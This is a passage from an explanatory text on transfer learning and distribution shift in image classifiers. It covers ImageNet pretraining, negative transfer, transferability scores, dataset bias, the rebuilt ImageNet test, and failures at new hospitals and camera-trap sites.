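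Pretraining still saved time. Averaged across the datasets, Inception v4 came close to its best result after 26 epochs when it started from ImageNet weights, compared with 444 when it started from random weights. Pretraining also raised accuracy more when labels were scarce. On the aircraft dataset, training from random weights caught up with fine-tuning at 1,600 pictures, or 16 of each aircraft model. The toll operator has 1,000 pictures of trucks, so pretraining would probably still raise accuracy, but perhaps not by much if the operator labelled several thousand more.

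### Pictures that did not come from the web

All 12 of those datasets came from the web, like ImageNet and unlike pictures from a gantry camera. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt repeated the comparison on six datasets collected for a practical purpose. They fine-tuned 19 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, and tuned the training settings for each. The table covers the networks above 70%. The slope is the points gained on the target for each additional point on ImageNet, with every target measure on a scale of 0 to 100.

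| Target task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap pictures | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in microscope pictures | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma in pictures of skin | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite pictures | 0.05 | 0.00 |

On these figures, a network that scored ten points higher on ImageNet would gain about three points on the proteins and a tenth of a point on eye disease. Most of the networks already scored above 99% on the satellite pictures, which left little room for improvement. There was plenty of room on eye disease, where Fang and colleagues raised their scores by at least 3 points with larger pictures, extra training data and more varied distortions of the training pictures. With those changes, a ResNet-50 scored 89.6 and the much deeper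 ResNet-152 scored 89.0, while the winning entry in a public competition had reached 93.6.

Fang and colleagues checked other explanations for the disagreement with the earlier study. A small number of classes can't be the reason, because the strong correlation also appeared on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. The training sets were also similar in size in both studies. The remaining explanation is where the images came from. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, the six practical datasets are further from ImageNet than the 12 from the web, although that measure is only a rough guide to how well features will transfer. The results don't show that pretraining was useless for these tasks, since Fang and colleagues compared pretrained networks only with one another, not with networks trained from random weights.

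Most of this evidence comes from networks trained on ImageNet's labels, and stronger backbones have since replaced them for general use. On Stanford Cars, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 do better with frozen backbones than Inception v4 did with all its weights fine-tuned. The small gain in 2018 therefore reflected the limits of ImageNet pretraining more than any general limit on transfer. DINOv3 learned without any labels, so features can transfer without source labels that resemble the target's. The colour experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a network trained only to name colours may learn little else.

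Stanford Cars is a favourable test for these backbones, however, because its pictures came from the web, as did most of the pictures they were trained on. Fang and colleagues suspect that a large enough network trained on enough web pictures will do well on almost any dataset taken from the web, but that the same can't be assumed for other pictures. On their six tasks, the large version of CLIP, an image-text network from 2021, beat all the ImageNet networks on four, and a variant that takes larger pictures did better still. Much of this advantage came from the networks' size and design. Among networks of the same design, training on CLIP's web data helped with the camera traps, the proteins and the cassava leaves, but had no clear benefit on the other three tasks. For gantry pictures, a current backbone is probably the best first choice, but its lead over older ones may be smaller than it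 is on web benchmarks.

### When the source does harm

Sometimes using the source leaves the target classifier worse off. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, gave this a formal definition:

negative transfer gap = *R*(*A*(*S*, *T*)) − *R*(*A*(∅, *T*))

*A* is a training method, *S* is the source data, *T* is the target data, and *R* is the expected error on the target. ∅ means that the method gets no source data. The gap is the error with source data minus the error without it, and transfer is negative when the gap is above zero. For example, if a method has an error rate of 15% with the source data and 11% without it, the gap is 4 percentage points.

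Both terms must use the same method. Otherwise, a poor method that used the source could do worse than a good one that didn't, and the source would wrongly appear harmful. Using the best possible method for each term doesn't work either, because the best method with the source could always ignore it, so the gap would never be above zero.

Wang and colleagues measured the gap on pictures of 31 kinds of object. The source pictures were product pictures from Amazon, and the target pictures were photographs taken with an SLR camera. Their method used domain confusion, which removes signs of a picture's origin from the features. The table shows accuracy on the SLR photographs when different shares of the target training pictures were labelled.

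| Target training pictures with labels | With Amazon pictures | Without them | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 2.5% | −73.7 |
| 10% | 78.6% | 50.2% | −28.4 |
| 30% | 80.2% | 78.7% | −1.5 |
| 50% | 84.5% | 89.1% | +4.6 |

The same source was indispensable when there were no target labels, but it became harmful once half of the training pictures had them. This happened because the network trained without the source improved faster as labels were added, while the source remained just as similar to the target. All the networks in the table started from ImageNet weights, so the 4.6-point loss came from adding the Amazon pictures, not from pretraining.

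Domain confusion can cause this kind of harm because it treats every source picture as useful. If some Amazon pictures have no real counterpart among the photographs, the backbone has to make their features resemble those of some photograph, possibly of a different object. Wang and colleagues therefore added a classifier that estimates the probability *D* that a picture and its label came from the target, and weighted each source picture by *D*/(1 − *D*) in training. A picture with *D* = 0.5 gets a weight of 1, and one with *D* = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.25. With half of the labels, this version scored 93.2%, about 4 points higher than training without the Amazon pictures.

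A pretrained network usually comes without its source data, so developers can't reweight the source pictures. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) adapts the definition of negative transfer to this case by comparing a fine-tuned network with one trained from scratch on the target. By that test, ImageNet pretraining rarely does harm, since fine-tuning nearly always beat training from random weights in the comparison of 16 networks. Harm may be more likely with medical pictures. Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, fine-tuned networks from 12 sources on each of three sets of abdominal scans. On all three, published networks of the same design trained only on the target scans did better than every fine-tuned one. But the differences were tiny and the published networks were trained with a different procedure, so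 this isn't firm evidence of negative transfer.

Developers can check for it by training another network from random weights and comparing it with the reused one on the same labelled target pictures. This is practical for a ResNet-50 and 1,000 pictures of trucks, but not for a backbone with billions of weights, because a few thousand labels are far too few to train one from scratch.

### Ranking candidates before training

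A developer may have dozens of checkpoints to choose from, and transferability scores are meant to rank them without fine-tuning each one. An early example is LEEP (log expected empirical prediction), which Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2020. It measures how well the labels a network already gives to pictures from the new task predict the correct labels.

To calculate LEEP, the developer runs every labelled target picture *x* through the network with its old head still attached. The head gives each source class *z* a probability, *θ*(*x*, *z*). The next step is to find how the target labels *y* are distributed among the pictures that the head assigns to *z*:

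*P*(*y*|*z*) = (sum of *θ*(*x*, *z*) over pictures with label *y*) / (sum of *θ*(*x*, *z*) over all pictures)

These proportions turn the old head into a crude target classifier. LEEP is the average logarithm of the probability that this classifier gives to the correct label *y*ᵢ of each of the *N* pictures:

LEEP = (1/*N*) Σᵢ ln [ Σ_z *P*(*y*ᵢ|*z*) *θ*(*x*ᵢ, *z*) ]

Suppose the target has equal numbers of pickups and articulated lorries, and the old head has two classes, "pickup" and "trailer truck". It gives "pickup" a probability of 0.8 for every real pickup and 0.2 for every lorry. Then *P*(pickup|"pickup") is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8, and *P*(pickup|"trailer truck") is 0.2. For a real pickup, the crude classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the same holds for a lorry, so LEEP is ln 0.68, or about −0.39. A head that gave both classes a probability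 of 0.5 for every picture would score ln 0.5, or about −0.69, and a perfect match would score 0.

LEEP can miss useful features because it relies on the old head's predictions. If the operator's car network labels every truck "not a car" with complete certainty, its LEEP score for five equally common truck types is ln 0.2, or −1.61, the same as for blind guessing. The backbone could still have excellent features for telling the types apart. LEEP also needs a class head, which backbones such as DINOv3 lack. A later score, LogME, avoids both problems by using only the features and the target labels. It estimates how probable the labels are under a linear model of the features, so it is closer to a quick test of linear probing.

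Researchers judge such scores by comparing how they rank the networks with how the networks rank by accuracy after fine-tuning. A common measure is Kendall's tau, which is the share of network pairs that the score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 expected for a random ranking. A weighted version gives more weight to the networks at the top.

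Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, examined the collection of 11 ImageNet networks that had produced the good results reported for many of these scores. LogME did best of the six scores they tested, with an average weighted tau of 0.57 over six datasets. A fixed ranking that ignored the target data and mostly put larger networks first reached 0.91. The collection contained several sizes of the same designs, and the larger ones nearly always performed better. When Singh and colleagues removed the oversized versions, every score's weighted tau fell below 0.6 on four of the six datasets. The difference between two networks' scores was also a poor guide to the difference in their accuracy. On pictures of cats and dogs, the same difference in LogME could correspond to half a point of accuracy or to two and a half.

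Claßen and colleagues tested seven scores, including LEEP and LogME, on eight sets of medical pictures. For breast ultrasound, they drew five random samples of about 27 pictures, each with the same mix of classes. Depending on the sample, LEEP ranked a network pretrained on abdominal scans first or fifth among the 12 candidates. LogME ranked a network pretrained on blood cells best in some samples and worst in another. More data made the rankings steadier, but even with the full training sets, they agreed poorly with the fine-tuning results.

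Faults in the scores only partly explain this, because the order after fine-tuning also changed with the sample. On breast ultrasound, the blood-cell network came third, sixth or tenth, depending on the sample. On another of the eight sets, all the candidates were nearly perfect, so their order depended on trivial differences that no score could be expected to predict.

Results from other groups are mixed. *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (2025) reports a tau of about 0.83 for LogME on two collections of surgical video, while another score, TransRate, tended to rank the better networks lower. In *On dataset transferability in medical image classification* (2024), which ranked ImageNet networks for 11 medical tasks, no score had a positive correlation on every task, and LEEP's correlations were mostly negative. A score that works on one group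 of networks and targets may therefore fail on another, and a developer can't tell whether it will without fine-tuning some of the candidates.

For small target sets, fine-tuning every candidate may take little enough energy to be practical. Claßen and colleagues report using 0.42 kilowatt-hours to fine-tune 12 candidates on 546 breast pictures, with up to 50 combinations of settings for each, and about 66 kilowatt-hours for a set of 97,477 retinal scans. Their ResNet-18s are smaller than the truck developers' ResNet-50s. But with 1,000 trucks and two checkpoints, the developers would save very little by calculating a score instead of fine-tuning both.

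## How much accuracy is lost on data assumed to be the same?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers retrained each network on labelled target pictures before measuring its accuracy. An operator who believes that nothing relevant has changed neither retrains the network nor measures its accuracy on the new pictures. To find out how much accuracy can be lost this way, researchers have tested trained classifiers, without changing their weights, on labelled pictures that someone might reasonably have assumed were like the training pictures.

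### Cars from six collections

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, ran this test with cars. They chose six public photograph collections that included labelled cars and were meant to show the ordinary visual world. They trained a classifier on each collection to pick out pictures containing a car, using 500 pictures with cars and 2,000 without. They then tested every classifier on all six collections, using 50 pictures with cars and 1,000 without each time.

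A classifier that always answered "not a car" would be right for 95% of these test pictures, so accuracy is a poor measure here. The test measured average precision instead. The pictures are sorted by the classifier's score for "car", highest first. For each real car in the list, we calculate the share of cars among the pictures from the top down to and including that one. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If a test had three cars and they came first, second and fifth, the shares would be 1, 1 and 3/5, and the average precision would be 87%. In the actual test, a random order would score about 5%.

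The table shows average precision in per cent, with the home results in bold.

| Trained on | SUN09 | LabelMe | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | MSRC | Mean elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | **28.2** | 29.5 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 16.9 | 21.9 | 19.8 |
| LabelMe | 14.7 | **34.0** | 16.7 | 22.9 | 43.6 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| PASCAL | 10.1 | 25.5 | **35.2** | 43.9 | 44.2 | 39.4 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet | 11.4 | 29.6 | 36.0 | **57.4** | 52.3 | 42.7 | 34.4 |
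| Caltech-101 | 7.5 | 31.1 | 19.5 | 33.1 | **96.9** | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| MSRC | 9.3 | 27.0 | 24.9 | 32.6 | 40.3 | **68.4** | 26.8 |

On average, the classifiers scored 53.4 when tested on the dataset each was trained on and 27.5 on other datasets, a drop of about half. The Caltech-101 classifier fell from 96.9 to 26.7, while the PASCAL classifier fell only from 35.2 to 32.6.

PASCAL's small loss is a little misleading, because its own test pictures were harder than some of the others. Comparing classifiers on the same test pictures avoids this problem. On PASCAL's pictures, the classifier trained on PASCAL scored 35.2 and the other five averaged 22.7, a gap of 12.5 points. A classifier trained on another dataset beat the one trained on the test dataset only once, when ImageNet's scored 36.0 on PASCAL.

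Each of these classifiers used a support vector machine, an older method for separating two classes, rather than a neural network. Its input was a count of how often certain kinds of small patch appeared in a picture. A current neural network would probably score much higher in every cell, so we can learn little about today's networks from the sizes of these losses. But the causes that Torralba and Efros suggest are properties of the pictures, so they apply to any classifier.

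Selection bias means that a collection favours some kinds of picture over others. ImageNet's cars, for example, included many racing cars. Capture bias comes from the habits of photographers, who tend to put the object in the middle. A web search for mugs returned almost nothing but mugs with the handle on the right. Label bias arises when people draw the boundaries of a class differently, so that one labeller may write "lawn" where another writes "grass". Negative-set bias comes from the pictures without the object. If all the boats in a collection are on water and few other pictures show water, a classifier can do well by recognizing water.

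*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* tested for negative-set bias, where a collection's pictures without cars are too limited a sample of what isn't a car. It used detectors, which also have to locate the car in the picture. Each detector was tested on cars from its own collection, first with that collection's pictures without cars and then with ones from all six collections. Average precision fell from 67.6 to 53.8 for SUN09, from 62.4 to 51.3 for LabelMe and from 56.3 to 47.1 for PASCAL. It didn't fall for ImageNet, whose pictures without cars were more varied. The toll operator's car network could have this weakness too, because it learned what isn't a car only from what passed under one gantry.

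Adding training images from a different dataset can make up for the mismatch, but it takes a lot of them. For detecting cars in PASCAL, Torralba and Efros estimated that one LabelMe example was worth 0.26 of a PASCAL example. A developer would need about 3,850 LabelMe examples to do as well as with 1,000 from PASCAL.

### Guessing which collection a picture came from

If all six collections had been random samples of the same world, nobody could have told which one a picture came from. Torralba and Efros also tested this by training a classifier to name a picture's collection, using 1,000 pictures from each of 12 collections. It was right for 39% of new pictures, compared with 8% for guessing. When the pictures showed only cars, cropped from the images in five collections, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

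Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with three much larger and more varied collections that developers use for pretraining. YFCC comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, while CC and DataComp contain captioned pictures from across the web. After training on a million pictures from each, a small ConvNeXt named the right source for 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty researchers who could browse the training pictures for as long as they liked averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He drew three sets at random from YFCC alone, and the network did no better than guessing on new pictures.

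They concluded that the network relied on more than technical traces, such as those left by file compression. Changing the colours, blurring the pictures or adding noise lowered accuracy by only about 4 to 10 points. But a network with just 7,000 weights reached 72.4%, far above the human average, which is odd if the task depends on understanding what the pictures show.

In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) attribute much of the result to image resolution. Original image sizes differ between the three collections. Resizing every image to 224 by 224 pixels leaves faint traces that depend on its original size, and a network can learn to recognize them. To show this, they gave meaningless textures to networks trained on the guessing task. When the textures were 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. At 640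 by 640, a common size in CC, they assigned 49% to 57% to CC.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every picture to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224 by 224, which partly hides the traces. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%, though some of that fall could be due to lost detail. In the other, they shrank each picture, restored it to its original size and kept only the difference between the two versions. Networks trained on these differences identified the right collection 88–89% of the time, more often than networks given the actual pictures.

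To estimate how much the collections' content differs, they sorted the pictures into three groups by their features from DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, without using the collections' names. About 47% of the pictures fell into the group matching their collection. Of these, the ones from CC mostly showed people, clothes and interiors, those from DataComp mostly showed products, logos and text, and those from YFCC mostly showed landscapes and streets.

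The 47% may be too low, because grouping finds only the most prominent differences among pictures. A linear head on the same features reached 67%. That figure may be too high, because the features still contain some traces of resolution. A linear head could also use them to distinguish pictures from artificially enlarged copies 77% of the time. The collections do differ in content, but by less than one would infer from the 84.7%.

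The experiments undermine a common reason for not testing, which is that the new pictures look like the old ones. A network can detect differences that people hardly notice, and an operator who installs a sharper camera changes the traces of resizing in every picture. But none of these figures measures lost accuracy, since a network may be able to tell two motorways apart and still label the trucks correctly on both.

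Liu and He also updated the comparison across collections. Their six collections share no labels, so they compared errors on the pretraining task instead. On each collection, the network trained on it had the lowest error, though sometimes by very little. On DataComp, the network trained on DataComp had an error of 1.772, compared with 1.787 for the network trained on LAION, which comes from the same web crawl, and 2.668 for the network trained on YFCC.

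### The rebuilt ImageNet test

Different people compiled the six car collections with different aims, so it isn't very surprising that classifiers did worse on collections they weren't trained on. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to remove such differences by building a second ImageNet test set, following the procedure for the first as closely as they could.

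Recht and colleagues collected candidate pictures from Flickr, as ImageNet's makers had done, and used only pictures uploaded in a similar period. They showed these in grids of 48 to paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who selected the pictures that contained a given object. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. A picture with a high selection frequency is usually easy to recognize. The grids also contained some of the original test pictures, so they could estimate how selection frequencies were distributed in the old test set. For each of the 1,000 classes, they chose ten new pictures whose selection frequencies matched that distribution, and removed wrongly labelled ones by hand.

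Every network's accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new pictures. A ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% to 67.0%, AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the most accurate network from 82.9% to 72.2%.

Let *S* be the old test set and *S*′ the new one, and let *D* and *D*′ be the distributions they came from. The drop then has three parts:

acc(*S*) − acc(*S*′) = [acc(*S*) − acc(*D*)] + [acc(*D*) − acc(*D*′)] + [acc(*D*′) − acc(*S*′)]

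The generalisation gap, acc(*D*′) − acc(*S*′), comes from the random choice of new pictures. With 10,000 pictures, the 95% margin of error is at most about 1 point, so chance can't explain an 11-point drop.

The adaptivity gap, acc(*S*) − acc(*D*), would arise if researchers had fitted their networks to the old test set. They had used it for almost a decade to choose designs and settings, so luck may have inflated the best scores. If this were the main cause, we would expect the newest networks to have gained much less on the new pictures than on the old ones. Instead, the scores followed this line, in per cent:

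acc_new = 1.11 × acc_orig − 20.2

A network that scored 80% on the old test would score 68.6% on the new one (1.11 × 80 − 20.2). It would lose 11.4 points, and its error rate would rise by more than half, from 20% to 31.4%. A network at 70% would lose 12.5 points. Each point gained on the old test therefore came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one, whereas growing adaptation to the old test would have made the gain on the new one smaller than one point. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation could still have caused a drop of the same size for every network.

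That leaves the distribution gap, acc(*D*) − acc(*D*′), as the most likely cause. To test how much the choice of pictures affected accuracy, the researchers assembled two more test sets from the same candidates. One contained pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, and the other contained the ten most often selected in each class.

| How they chose the new pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
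|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old test set | 73% | −11.8 |
| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 |
| Most often selected | 93% | +2.1 |

All three sets came from Flickr and had correct labels, yet average accuracy varied by about 14 points between them.

### The dispute over the drop

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) argues that the matched set was harder than the original, because ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how easy a picture is. Judging by average selection frequency, which was 73% for the matched set and 71% for the original, the two should have been equally easy.

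They compare the problem to matching coins. Suppose one pile contains coins with two heads and another contains fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and picks the fair coins that came up heads every time, about one in 1,000 of the fair coins. These have the same results as the two-headed coins, but they will average five heads on the next ten flips.

The candidates from Flickr were harder to recognize on average than ImageNet's pictures, which had already been through a selection. If a candidate and an ImageNet picture both got eight votes out of ten, the candidate was therefore more likely to have got some of its votes by luck. In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues calculate how much of the new set resembles the old one:

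share like ImageNet = *n* / (*n* + *α* + *β*)

Here *n* is the number of workers per picture, and *α* and *β* describe how the candidates' true selection frequencies vary. If *α* and *β* are both 2, the share with ten workers is 10/14, or 71%, and the remaining 29% of the new set is no easier than the unsorted candidates. With 40 workers, the share rises to 91%.

Engstrom and colleagues then showed both test sets to new workers, 40 per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set was harder. Both figures are higher than Recht and colleagues found, probably because Engstrom and colleagues screened their workers more strictly. But they also found the bias in the earlier data. When they rebuilt the matched set with five votes per picture instead of ten, which adds noise, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

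To estimate the drop without this bias, they reweighted the new pictures to make them as easy as the old ones. Using the 40-worker frequencies directly reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those frequencies are still noisy, and a standard statistical correction reduced the drop further, to 4.6. A model of the true frequencies gave 3.6 points, with a margin of error of 1.5. By this last estimate, the noisy matching accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points. The exact share depends on the model, but it is at least half under all three methods. More of the drop might disappear if the model allowed for some workers being more likely than others to select pictures.

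The correction also weakens the argument about adaptation. The slope of the line falls from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, so the newer networks no longer clearly gain more on the new test than on the old one, though there is still no clear sign that they gain less.

Both groups agree that the networks make many more mistakes on the new pictures. The correction lowers the estimated loss on new data that are as similar as intended, from 12 points to probably about 4. The other 8 come from pictures that people also find slightly harder to recognize. An operator could easily suffer both losses, because nothing ensures that a second motorway's pictures are as easy as the first's.

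People may not notice when pictures become harder for a network. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test set, and the networks' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points. In a small trial, people did about equally well on the old and new pictures that were hardest for the networks.

### Accuracy at home and elsewhere

On the rebuilt ImageNet test, the networks lost a lot of accuracy but kept almost the same order. The theory available at the time gave no reason to expect this. It limits the loss with inequalities such as:

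|acc(*D*) − acc(*D*′)| ≤ *d*(*D*, *D*′)

where *d* measures how different the two distributions are. If *d* is 0.2, a network with 90% at home could score anywhere from 70% to 100% on the new data, and one with 85% at home could overtake it.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, investigated how often the order holds. They trained more than 3,000 classifiers, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers, and measured each one's accuracy on data like its training data and on shifted data. They plotted the accuracies on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy *p* with Φ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2, so points near the top count for more, as with log odds. For many shifts, the results lay close to a straight line:

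Φ⁻¹(acc_new) = *u* × Φ⁻¹(acc_orig) + *v*

The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between networks on the rebuilt ImageNet test and 98.4% on satellite pictures from later years, where Miller and colleagues scored each network on the region of the world where it did worst. On camera-trap pictures of animals at new locations, the figure was 88% for networks pretrained on ImageNet but only 54% for those trained from random weights. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) notes that several earlier benchmark studies found the same strong linear relation.

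In experiments on CIFAR-10, training for longer, changing the settings or adding source pictures only moved a classifier along the line. If this held for the truck network, more labelled pictures from the first motorway would raise its accuracy on both roads, but it would still do worse on the second by about the amount the line predicts.

Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model that would produce such a line. Each network has a skill *s*, and the difficulty of the pictures follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The network's accuracy is then:

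accuracy = Φ((*s* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + 1))

If the new pictures are harder on average but equally varied in difficulty, every network's accuracy falls by the same amount on the probit scale. The ImageNet results roughly fit this. ResNet-152's accuracy fell by 0.34 and AlexNet's by 0.31, although their accuracies were more than 20 percentage points apart. A fall of 0.34 would take a network from 80% to 69%, but would take a network at 95% only to about 90%. This would explain why more accurate networks lost fewer percentage points.

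Miller and colleagues derive a line from a different model, which also suggests when to expect exceptions. Each of two classes forms a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. In the new context, the distance between the clouds' centres shrinks by a factor *α*, the clouds spread out by a factor *γ*, and the centres also move in a random direction. For a linear classifier, this gives:

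Φ⁻¹(acc_new) ≈ (*α*/*γ*) × Φ⁻¹(acc_orig)

With *α* = 0.7 and *γ* = 1, an accuracy of 95% on the original data falls to about 87.5% on the shifted data. The random movement hardly matters, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the one the classifier uses. It does matter if the shift affects the features a network relies on, as it can when the network has learned shortcuts. The linear relationship between the two accuracies can also break down if the clouds of data points change shape instead of just spreading out.

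Miller and colleagues tested the effect of shape by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. The line accounted for 44% of the variation between networks when the noise was independent for every pixel, and 93% when the noise varied in the same pattern as the images.

Pretraining can produce a different line, perhaps because the pretraining pictures already contain the conditions found in the new context. On the camera-trap pictures, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from random weights, but on the satellite pictures both followed the same line. Accuracy above the line is called effective robustness, and it distinguishes networks that handle a shift better from those that are more accurate everywhere.

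The most serious exception in Miller and colleagues' study was tumour detection in tissue slides. Networks that scored 95% on slides from the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. The results still varied widely when the researchers averaged each network's score over ten training runs. A developer could not have used scores from the original hospitals to tell which of these networks would work at the new one.

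The networks that score best on the original data can even be among the worst on the shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which have no real bearing on the label, can produce this negative correlation. Without labels from the second motorway, the toll operator can't know which of these patterns applies there. Even if the relation follows a line, finding its slope and position requires testing several networks on labelled pictures from the new road.

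## What happened when classifiers were moved to new hospitals, roads and forests?

Researchers have tested trained networks at hospitals, wildlife camera sites and roads that the training pictures didn't cover. We know how well the networks did only because the researchers had labels for the new pictures or watched the networks in use.

### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a neural network trained to find pneumonia at one hospital could find it at another, where chest X-rays show the same organs in much the same position. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* used 158,323 X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and Indiana University's patient care network. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of a convolutional network pretrained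 on ImageNet, one on NIH X-rays, one on Mount Sinai's and one on both.

The hospitals treated different kinds of patients. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable scanners, which hospitals use for inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays were labelled positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Part of this gap arose because a Mount Sinai X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility. The same X-ray could therefore have had different correct labels at different hospitals, which is concept shift.

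Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the table, bold marks tests on new patients from the same source as the training data.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
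|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | **0.750** | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | **0.802** | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | **0.931** | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one hospital did worse at the other. They also scored a little lower in Indiana, but only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, so those differences could be due to chance. The network trained on both hospitals had the largest drop in score, from 0.931 to 0.815.

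However, the 0.931 was misleading even for the two hospitals that supplied the training data. The network scored 0.733 on NIH X-rays alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai X-rays alone, so it did no worse in Indiana than at either of those hospitals. The pooled score was higher because Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia and only 20% of the others, which made the hospital a strong clue to the diagnosis. A rule that used only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, scored 0.861 on the pooled test.

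The difference is large for a hospital that wants to screen patients. With the cut-off set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network cleared 71% of the X-rays without pneumonia in the pooled test but only 23% in Indiana. Zech and colleagues set the cut-off separately for each test, so even the Indiana result depended on having labels from Indiana.

To check that the network was using the difference between hospitals, the researchers drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied the pneumonia rate at each. A network trained with a rate of 5% at both hospitals scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. A network trained with rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH scored 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. A developer who saw only the scores from Mount Sinai and NIH would have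 chosen the second network, which did worse in Indiana.

The Indiana test revealed the loss, but the researchers had to do more work to find the clues. A separate network trained to name the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One strong clue was a metal token that technicians place in a corner of the picture to mark left or right, though most other parts of the picture were also enough on their own to identify the hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished emergency patients from inpatients correctly in all 6,254 X-rays. The researchers had to look through the pictures themselves to notice that the two departments had scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's X-rays were stored with black and white reversed. Inpatients had pneumonia more often, so the type of scanner could be a clue to pneumonia even within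 one hospital.

### Animals at new camera sites

Camera traps are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or movement. Biologists who put one in a new location would like to reuse the classifier they already have. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested this with new locations as similar to the old ones as they could make them. Their 57,868 pictures came from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, so the region and its species stayed the same, and no photographer's habits could affect the pictures. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten cameras, then tested it on pictures from other days at those ten and on pictures from nine new ones. The new locations differed mainly in background, lighting, camera type and angle of view.

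An Inception-v3 network, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on these animals, mislabelled 19.1% of the pictures at the familiar sites and 41.0% at the new ones. When the researchers removed most of the background by cropping each picture to a box that people had drawn around the animal, both error rates more than halved, to 8.1% and 19.6%. The rate at the new sites was still more than twice the rate at the familiar ones.

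The overall mix of species was similar in the two tests, so a change in which animals appear can't easily explain the gap. More pictures from the same cameras wouldn't have closed it either. In a separate experiment on pictures cropped to the animals, using all the pictures from each training camera instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy at the new sites only from 80.6% to 83.4%. Beery and colleagues estimate that a species needed about 10,000 training pictures to reach the same error rate at new sites as it did with 500 at familiar ones, though individual species varied widely around the lines used for this estimate. They also tried a form of domain confusion, which brought no improvement.

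The failure could be detected because experts had already sorted the pictures by species. The network's confidence scores sometimes gave little sign of an error. In one burst of three pictures, it labelled a bobcat as a cat every time, with an average confidence of 0.82. A biologist who installed the network at a new site and didn't check its labels could have ended up with plausible but wrong species counts.

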